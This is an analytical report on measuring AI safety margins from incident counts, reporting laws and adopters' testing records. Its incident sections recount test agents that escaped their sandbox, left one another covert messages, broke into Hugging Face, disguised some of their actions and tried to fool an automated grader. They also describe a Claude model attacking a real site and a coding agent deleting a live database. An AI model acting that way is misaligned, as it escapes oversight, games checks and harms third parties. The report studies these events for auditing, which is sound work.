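### Adjusting a count for use and detection

The number of reported incidents, N, is the product of three quantities:

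N = U × r × d

U is the amount of use, r is the true number of incidents per unit of use, and d is the share of incidents that somebody detects and reports. Assessing safety margins requires r, but databases provide only N, the number of reported incidents.

Suppose reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year while use doubles. If detection has not changed, incidents per unit of use have fallen by a quarter. If detection improved from 50 percent of incidents to 75 percent, there were actually 200 incidents in both years, so the true rate has halved. If detection instead got much worse, the true rate could have risen even with the same number of reports.

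| Share of incidents detected | True incidents, first year | True incidents, second year | Change per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 200 | 300 | Down 25% |
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 200 | 200 | Down 50% |
| Falls from 75% to 50% | 133 | 300 | Up 12.5% |

Harm can increase even as the incident rate falls. In the top row, each use of AI became safer, but the number of incidents rose by 100. A regulator concerned with total damage should therefore track the number of incidents as well as the rate.

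Counting customers can also understate the growth in use, for example if customers typed questions last year but let agents work overnight this year. Hours of agent work would be a better unit, but outsiders seldom have that figure.

Another measure is the number of days from an event to its disclosure. This is best split into the time the developer took to notice the event, which depends on its monitoring, and the time it then took to disclose it, which depends on its willingness to publish.

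The share of incidents that developers find before outsiders do is also informative. A low share suggests weak monitoring, but it could also mean that developers don't disclose what they find, so only outsiders' discoveries become public.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and reports of the same event share one incident number. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828.

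The database is growing faster than before. It added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). But Atherton warns that clusters of incidents in the database partly reflect what its researchers were working on. Of the first 122 incidents in the 2026 batch, only 41 are dated May to July 2026, and one dates from 2020. After noticing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press and added a cluster of older cases from that small country.

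Most of the entries also give little information about how long developers test their models. Atherton put 27 of the 148 in a group for scams and impersonation and 25 in one for political influence. Only 11 were in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which is closest to the dangers developers test for before release.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 cases in November 2026, roughly ten times as many. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects the cases from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models then sort them. The total includes both *incidents*, which have caused harm, and *hazards*, which plausibly could, so a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years is counted as a case.

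The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older cases, so a jump in recorded incidents around that date may not reflect a real increase. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to enter the monitor as a separate event. A later step merges similar entries, but a story that emerges over several weeks could still count more than once. Entries can also be dated months after the event. For example, one dated 10 November 2026 is about an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website in June.

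The OECD adjusts for growth by dividing its incident count by the number of AI-related news events. Its presentation *AI incidents analysis and trends* found this share stable while the absolute number rose, and the OECD now reports on the monitor's website that the share has fallen. But a boom also produces a lot of news about stock sales and data centres, so the share could fall even if AI is causing just as much harm per user.

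### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, but they could all download software from the same internal service. The agents found a way to leave each other messages there, and later used the service to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

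| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents | 70 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees some of this activity | 56 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 24 |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; responders find that agents had taken control of the software service | 16 |
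| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | 14 |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild their message board and regain internet access | 13 |
| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face's systems | 10 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it | 5 |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | 2 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 1 |
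| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 0 |

The disclosure lag was 1 day measured from when OpenAI understood what had happened, 10 days from the start of the break-in, and 56 days from the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI published quickly once it knew, but it failed to detect the break-in promptly. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came eight days after it began.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, within a few days, using AI to flag suspicious signals. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert. OpenAI connected the two attacks after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have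 traced the attack themselves. An observer should record that Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in before OpenAI, the developer, identified its cause.

The full account took weeks to emerge. Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, 60 days after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report for its account of the alert. Measuring the lag only up to a company's first statement can therefore miss some of the most important facts.

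This incident should also not be confused with another. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that on 20 July OpenAI had described a different model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What the investigators blamed

OpenAI blamed its training, the test itself and missing safeguards. During training, some agents had earned rewards for solving tasks in ways OpenAI did not intend, which may have taught them to probe the systems around them. The hacking test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Some of those may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

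The agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In later runs of the same test, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires turning off the filters that block hacking, but OpenAI could have monitored the agents more closely without changing their scores.

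Neither OpenAI's reports nor METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites haste as a cause, but METR's investigation was not designed to find it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, relying heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI set the dates they covered, which left out the warnings in May. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes.

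OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says the text notes every important removal. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that, in some judgement calls, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

So the published evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI was hurrying. The tests resumed two days after responders found that agents had taken over the software service, which could reflect schedule pressure or just confidence in the repairs. An auditor could ask who approved the restart, when the results were due, and whether anyone asked for more time. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

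The public evidence fits drift better than racing. A team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand its importance. Vaughan found that warnings also failed to reach the right people at NASA. The outage was also a near miss that led to a narrow repair, which the agents got around within days.

Early accounts of the agents' motives were partly wrong. Many articles said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated marker worked so that they could fool it. They expected the marker to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Anyone classifying incidents by cause should treat the cause as provisional until an investigation is complete.

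One possible cause remains hard to assess because OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

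### Anthropic's incidents and the European inquiries

In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Amodei called the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry similar but less severe.

Anthropic mainly blamed the design of a test. Anthropic's staff had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and had given an imaginary target the same name as a real website, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). If that explanation is complete, Claude attacked a real site because it thought the site was part of the test. A second person checking the set-up might have prevented this, so an auditor should ask whether anyone checked it and how long they had.

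Tim Hua, writing on the forum LessWrong, disputed Anthropic's account. He argued that all three models had rationalised their actions, and he urged Anthropic to examine the models' internal states before deciding what they had believed. In August, Anthropic's list of unanswered questions included whether the models had knowingly ignored evidence about their surroundings. The answer affects which safety margins were too thin. Anthropic needs better test set-ups either way, but if the models knowingly ignored the evidence, it also needs to change how it trains them.

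One company's disclosure of such an incident can prompt others to search their old records or publish what they already knew, so disclosures from three companies within weeks may not mean a sudden outbreak. An observer should plot these incidents by the date they happened and leave out any whose date is unknown.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. Observers should not count the investigations as new incidents, because they concern events the companies had already disclosed. The investigations would be useful to observers for any internal records the Commission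 publishes.

### When reporting became compulsory

A new reporting law can raise an incident count even if nothing has become less safe. For example, if a developer finds 30 incidents a year and publishes 10 of them, a law that makes it report all 30 would triple the count.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
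| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as some used in hiring | Depends on severity | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement |

SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents". Most of the examples in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. One example, which requires no injury, is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

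The deadline also depends on what counts as discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it. If the 27 June alert counted as discovery, the deadline would have been 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the break-in. A company that is slow to recognise an incident gets more time to report it.

Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law therefore won't necessarily cause a jump in entries in public databases in 2026. The first totals will have no earlier year for comparison and will be due just as New York's law takes effect. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also give the state summaries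 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. Only the start of the duties should directly affect a count of reports.

The EU's voluntary code gives developers of general-purpose models more exact deadlines, such as two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, three months after the legal duty to report began, and could not fine developers until August 2026. Reports could have increased at any of those three points. The rules for high-risk systems are separate, as Latham & Watkins explain, and The National Law Review reported their postponement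 in July 2026.

Aviation and health care collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes. An AI law that also covered near misses might have made OpenAI report the takeover of its software service on 5 July, six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a law would also produce many more reports.

The safest way to account for the start dates of reporting laws is to keep compulsory reports, voluntary disclosures and press reports in separate series. If only the compulsory series rises soon after a law takes effect, the law probably caused the rise. A rise in incidents that outsiders discovered while no rules changed is better evidence of thinner safety margins.

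### When visible misbehaviour is reassuring

A developer that reports many incidents may be safer than one that reports few. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, detects 80 percent of them and publishes those 16. Another has 40, detects 20 percent and publishes those 8. Judged by published reports alone, the second developer would look safer, even though it had twice as many incidents.

In June 2026, METR thought that a developer which catches and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. It based this view on several of OpenAI's practices. OpenAI avoided training GPT-5.6 Sol to make its written reasoning look better, training that could have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also monitored internal use extensively and told METR about the incidents it found.

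The Hugging Face break-in tested METR's argument within weeks. The agents reasoned openly, and one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". This openness helped METR later reconstruct much of their thinking. But OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the test, so the openness did not help OpenAI stop the break-in. METR's argument therefore holds only where someone monitors the agents and acts on what they see.

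The agents were also learning to hide evidence. In about 7 percent of the records METR checked, they had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, includes none in which an agent effectively erased evidence or disabled a monitor. If agents get better at this, reported misbehaviour could fall because they are hiding it, as METR feared. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

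METR's catalogue also shows how unevenly companies disclose incidents. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. That difference could come entirely from how much each company published, rather than how often its models misbehaved. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

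An auditor inside a company could measure the monitors' detection rate directly by staging misbehaviour and counting how many cases they catch. If the monitors caught 30 of 50 staged cases, the detection rate would be about 60 percent for that kind of behaviour, and the auditor could adjust the reported count accordingly. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot, so the true rate could be lower.

### Staff who leave and warn

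Staff can know about things that never appear in incident reports, such as a test that managers cut short without visible harm. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. In an essay that month, Amodei gave the company's position that it had tried to put caution before speed.

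David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Coxon and Hubinger disagree less about the long-term danger than about whether the companies are handling it responsibly. Coxon's warning about extinction is a forecast, and working at Anthropic gives him only a limited advantage in making it, but he was better placed to judge how the company behaved. Robinson was well placed to know whether OpenAI's safety reports matched what its testers found, but outsiders can't check a verdict as general as "broken". Neither allegation, as reported, identifies a test that a company skipped or a release that it rushed.

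What a witness can establish may matter more than how alarmed the witness is, as an example with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company's safety margins are shrinking. In a large company, somebody may resign with a general warning in any case. If that happens in 90 percent of years when margins are shrinking and 60 percent of years when they are not, a resignation raises the observer's estimate from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose instead that a former employee names a required test that the company skipped, and documents confirm it. If that happens in 30 percent of years when margins are shrinking and 3 percent of years when they are not, the estimate rises from 50 to 91 percent.

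Staff who speak publicly about their employer's safety work are not a random sample. People who are content with that work have little reason to say so, which makes public testimony too negative. Others may be worried but keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, or because they hope to improve things from inside, which has the opposite effect. Two resignations are too few to show which effect is larger.

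The two departures are also not fully independent evidence, because both came within months of the Hugging Face incident and Robinson's became public during the surge of attention to AI risk after Coxon's. The Financial Times's eight sources on OpenAI were equally self-selected, but they made a more specific claim, about the number of days available for testing.

The number of resignations is a poor measure for the same reason as the number of incidents. SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers since 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025), which could encourage more staff to speak up. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If staff follow his advice, resignations will rise even if the companies test as they did before. Those resignations could also shrink safety margins by removing the people most likely to object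 to a rushed release.

An investigator following up on a warning should ask the witness when things happened, which tests were involved, and who made each decision, then look for documents or colleagues that can confirm the answers. One indirect way to check Robinson's claim is to see whether OpenAI's system cards become less detailed or less candid now that someone else leads the writing.

An anonymous survey of all technical staff would reduce self-selection. An outside body could ask everyone, twice a year, whether they had seen a required safety test shortened or skipped in the previous six months. It should publish the response rate with the results, because the staff who answer may also differ from those who don't.

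## Checking whether adopters test less

Even if a developer's staff answered a survey honestly, their answers would reveal little about what a hospital or bank did with the model after buying it. Adopters far outnumber developers, so surveys and statistics work better for them than for developers. But few adopters publish anything about their tests, so the best evidence comes from official surveys and from sectors where the law requires records.

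### Five parts of an adopter's margin

An adopter can test a system on its own data before use, pilot it with a few users, limit what it may do, have people review its output, and keep a tested way to switch it off.

| Part of the margin | Indicator | How the indicator can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Share of deployments with a documented test | The file may contain only the developer's test report |
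| Pilot period | Days from the model's release to live use, and how many of them were a pilot | The supplier may replace the model behind a running service without a new pilot |
| Limits | Actions the system can take without approval | The system may have wider access than the written rules allow |
| Human review | Share of output reviewed, and share of planted errors caught | Reviewers may approve nearly everything |
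| Switch-off | Time to roll back in the latest drill | A drill may leave out actions that nobody can undo |

The number of days from release to live use needs the most careful interpretation because it can include time not spent testing. One bank might go live on day 40 after 35 days of contract talks and 5 days of testing, while another goes live on day 20 with three times as much testing, 15 days. Tests should also resemble real work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends running complete tasks in a copy of the live environment and deciding beforehand which of the agent's decisions need human approval.

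Reviewers can also miss many errors even when they check all the output. A reviewer who checks 100 answers in an eight-hour day has nearly five minutes for each, but one who checks 1,000 has 29 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore suggests tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. Reviewers who check everything but catch 30 percent of errors stop fewer than reviewers who check a random half and catch 80 percent of the errors in it, or about 40 percent of the total.

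*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that a plan for switching off an agent specify the limits the agent must not cross, the data that would reveal a breach, the action that reverses the damage, and the time allowed. An adopter can then cause a fault on purpose and time the recovery.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents that take many steps may cost more than most adopters can afford. An adopter that runs few tests before use therefore isn't necessarily careless, but it relies more on the limits it sets and on its reviewers.

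### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through a route called 510(k), which does not require companies to run prospective tests on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

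The 43 percent is inflated because the FDA had cleared many of the devices recently, so some later recalls had not happened yet. An estimate that allows for this still shows that recalls come early. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and a further 3.1 percent in the next two years combined.

An earlier study found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in 903 devices. Companies had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But for a typical device with no reported safety problems, the adjusted estimates of recall within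 a year were 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges were wide and overlapping. Part of the raw gap probably reflects the kind of device, since companies had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they are not independent. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in the earlier study.

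These studies come closest to examining investment when they compare public and private companies. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78 percent from established public companies and 97 percent from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing public companies to launch faster, and call for more research.

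Larger sales could produce much of the difference in recalls. The study's totals imply that a recall covered roughly 10,000 units on average at a public company and about 1,500 at a private one. Suppose two devices have the same fault, which appears once a year in every 10,000 units. The chance that anyone sees it within a year is about 14 percent with 1,500 units in use and 63 percent with 10,000. The public company would face more recalls even if both companies had tested equally well.

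Lee and colleagues did not adjust for units sold, so their comparison doesn't show investor pressure. The missing validation is more suggestive, but that finding covers only recalled devices. A better study would compare recalls per unit sold, or follow the same companies before and after they go public.

### How hospitals check AI

The recall figures mostly reflect how well manufacturers tested their devices. Hospitals can add a check on their own patients, which matters because even a widely used model can perform poorly. Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in a test at a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalisations. It scored 0.63 on a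 scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below the advertised performance. A hospital could have discovered this before anyone relied on the model by running it for long enough during normal care with its predictions hidden from doctors.

Hospitals seem to be checking more of their AI. In the American Hospital Association's surveys, among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. These figures are self-reported, and only about half of hospitals responded, but they are a rare case of adopters answering the same question in two successive years of rising AI investment.

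Predictive models are simpler than the generative AI behind the current boom. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey to identify which hospitals adopted generative AI first. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5 percent already used it in their patient-record systems, and another 24.7 percent planned to start within a year.

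| Checks on most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| None of the three | 28% | 19% | 52% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were more likely to want generative AI, but among hospitals that used or planned to use it, only half of those that did all three had already started, compared with 59 percent of those that did none consistently. This fits the idea that careful adopters wait until they are ready, although the survey did not cover their reasons for waiting. Some of the hospitals that started first had little experience testing AI.

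The survey is also evidence against a simple link between profit and haste. Generative AI was in use at 6.5 percent of for-profit hospitals, compared with 41 percent of non-profit ones. About half of the for-profit hospitals planned to start within a year, so a later survey could show whether they caught up and how much they tested the tools before using them.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), told its chief AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (US Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models.

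The memo requires the department to be able to field a new model within 30 days, but it doesn't clearly oblige every unit to use every model. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described the requirement more strongly, reporting that the latest models "must be deployed" in that time. The memo doesn't specify how many of the 30 days are for testing.

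Other parts of the memo are better evidence of a willingness to accept thinner margins. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where blockers should be eliminated, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment in seven leading projects, but no equivalent reports on testing.

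For comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). That cloud was cut off from outside networks, so some of the 18 months probably went on engineering and security approvals that later models can reuse. The change from 18 months to 30 days therefore doesn't mean testing time fell by 94 percent. A delay after public release also has some value of its own, because other users may find faults in the meantime.

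In the memo, Hegseth gives a race with rival militaries as his motive, not pressure from investors, though he planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing in AI. His target is evidence of what he intended, but to find out whether military testing has shrunk, an auditor would need the dates when each model arrived, passed its tests and went into use, and a list of the requirements the board waived.

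### Testing duties in civilian agencies

Other parts of the US government have to publish more. Federal agencies must list their uses of AI and report on the safeguards for "high-impact" ones, such as systems that help decide benefits or guide police work. These safeguards include testing before deployment, monitoring and a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 list. Agencies reported established testing for 45 of them and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

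A blank means that the agency did not document a test where it was supposed to, though it may still have tested the system. The list also includes systems that agencies had not yet deployed, for which a test in progress is normal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information.

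Worse record-keeping probably explains much of the one-year fall in reported impact assessments. In December 2024, agencies reported finishing assessments for more than 80 percent of the uses that affected people's rights or safety. In the 2025 list, they reported established assessments for 37 of 445 uses, or 8 percent. The government had changed the definition and the reporting rules in between, and the assessments finished in 2024 still existed. An investigator could settle whether record-keeping explains the fall by asking for the 2024 assessments and checking whether agencies had updated them for the systems now in use.

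Agencies can also avoid the duties by reclassifying a system. The 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two lists. Of those in the stricter category in 2024, 175 stayed and 32 left, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight others entered the category. An observer should examine the 32 individually, because a system can lose its testing duty without becoming less dangerous.

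Some agencies may have been cautious. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage were still in a pilot or an earlier stage, and agencies had retired 314 of 3,611 systems. The list doesn't record whether those 314 failed a test, cost too much or were replaced by newer models, so the number alone is weak evidence that agencies withdraw unsafe systems.

### What businesses report

The best official survey of businesses is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and found 700 that used AI. Of these, 67 percent reported significant human input or checking of the output, and 2 percent reported none.

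In longer interviews with 100 businesses, the checking sounded less formal. Most left it to whoever had used the AI, and only a few had a set procedure. Most also said their doubts about AI had not delayed them. Among adopters, 71 percent said they had considered AI for about a year before deploying it, but the question asked for the nearest year and the published answers start at one. A business that had thought about it for a month may have given the same answer as one that spent a year on trials.

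Only 7 percent of the businesses using AI had agents, so the survey mostly describes people checking text from chatbots. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents directly, through interviews about 20 systems and a survey covering 86 systems in use or in pilots. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that gave different versions to different users. In its survey, 74 percent of respondents relied on people to check the agent's work, although only 31 answered that question.

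These teams made up for weak tests with tight limits on their agents. About 68 percent of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and some could only read data or write reports for an engineer. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade broke their systems. These practices are good evidence of restraint, but Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks, which probably include unusually skilled teams.

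Neither survey can show a trend, because each was conducted only once. Agents have become much more capable since 2025. If Pan and colleagues repeated their survey and found that the typical agent now took 200 steps before anyone checked its work, while most teams still had no test tasks, that would be strong evidence of a thinner safety margin.

### An agent that deleted a company's data

In April 2026, a coding agent used a single command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a model less than three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

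TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jeremy Crane, the founder, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. By his account, Railway, the company's cloud provider, let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent should have been confined to a test environment, but its access tokens had permissions broad enough to reach the live one.

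The deletion took nine seconds, so human review could not have helped once the agent had sent the command. A token with narrower permissions or a separate backup would have helped. PocketOS would also have found the problem beforehand if it had practiced restoring its data without that volume. The public account doesn't establish how long PocketOS had tested the agent or whether it was in a hurry, so the case shows missing limits and an untested rollback, but not that the boom caused them.

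The cause is even harder to establish when the company disputes it. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". The reference was later removed. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was user error. An auditor investigating such a failure should ask for the first version of the incident record as well as the final one.

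### When each side counts on the other's testing

A developer may expect adopters to test its model for their own uses, while adopters assume the developer has already found the serious faults. Each can then cut its own testing because it trusts the other's, as teams inside one company can.

Suppose a model has 1,000 faults, and the developer's check and the adopter's check each miss 20 percent of them. The developer misses 200. If the adopter's check is independent, it misses 20 percent of those 200, so 40 faults, or 4 percent, get past both. If the adopter merely repeats the developer's tests, it misses the same 200, and the combined miss rate is still 20 percent. In general,

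P(both miss) = P(developer misses) × P(adopter misses, given that the developer missed)

and the last term is 20 percent for independent checks but 100 percent for repeated ones.

| Developer misses | Adopter's check | Faults that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Independent, misses 20% | 40 |
| 20% | Partly overlapping, misses half of what the developer missed | 100 |
| 20% | Repeats the developer's tests | 200 |
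| 40% | Independent, misses 40% | 160 |
| 40% | Repeats the developer's tests | 400 |

In the fourth row, both sides have relaxed because they trust each other. Each now misses twice as many faults as before, but four times as many get past both. Someone who checked only one side would underestimate the increase.

Real checks probably overlap a good deal. An adopter may reuse the developer's benchmark, or ask the same model to grade its own work. About half of those who answered Pan and colleagues' question on methods used an AI model as a judge, though many combined it with human checks. Tests on the adopter's own data and tests by staff who know the work are more likely to be independent, because they cover conditions that the developer never saw.

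An auditor with access to both the developer and the adopter can measure how often their checks miss the same faults. The auditor could plant 100 faults in a test version of a system and give it to both teams separately. If each team misses 20 faults and about 4 of those are missed by both, the checks are close to independent. If both teams miss nearly the same 20, the second check adds almost nothing. A buyer or an insurer without that access can still require the developer and the adopter to list the tests each has run and the tests each expects the other to run. If a serious risk appears only in the lists of expected tests, neither has tested for it.

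## Combining the indicators into a verdict

The testing windows, framework changes, incident reports and adopters' records that an auditor collects will probably conflict, so anyone who already thinks safety margins are shrinking or growing can find support for that view. A team of two or three people can reach a more trustworthy verdict if they decide what would count as evidence before they look at the data.

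### Writing the plan first

The plan needs a hypothesis more specific than "the boom is making AI less safe," so that testing could prove it wrong. One such hypothesis is that a developer gives the same outside tester fewer business days when it is under pressure to release a model than in quieter months, for upgrades of similar size.

The team then picks one main indicator, such as the number of business days from when the tester receives the final checkpoint to the tester's last result. For every other indicator, the team writes down whether a rise or a fall would support the hypothesis. A fall in expert-hours clearly would, but a rise in reported incidents might only reflect better monitoring. The plan could therefore count only the incidents that outsiders discovered and divide by usage.

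A team with many main indicators is likely to get at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

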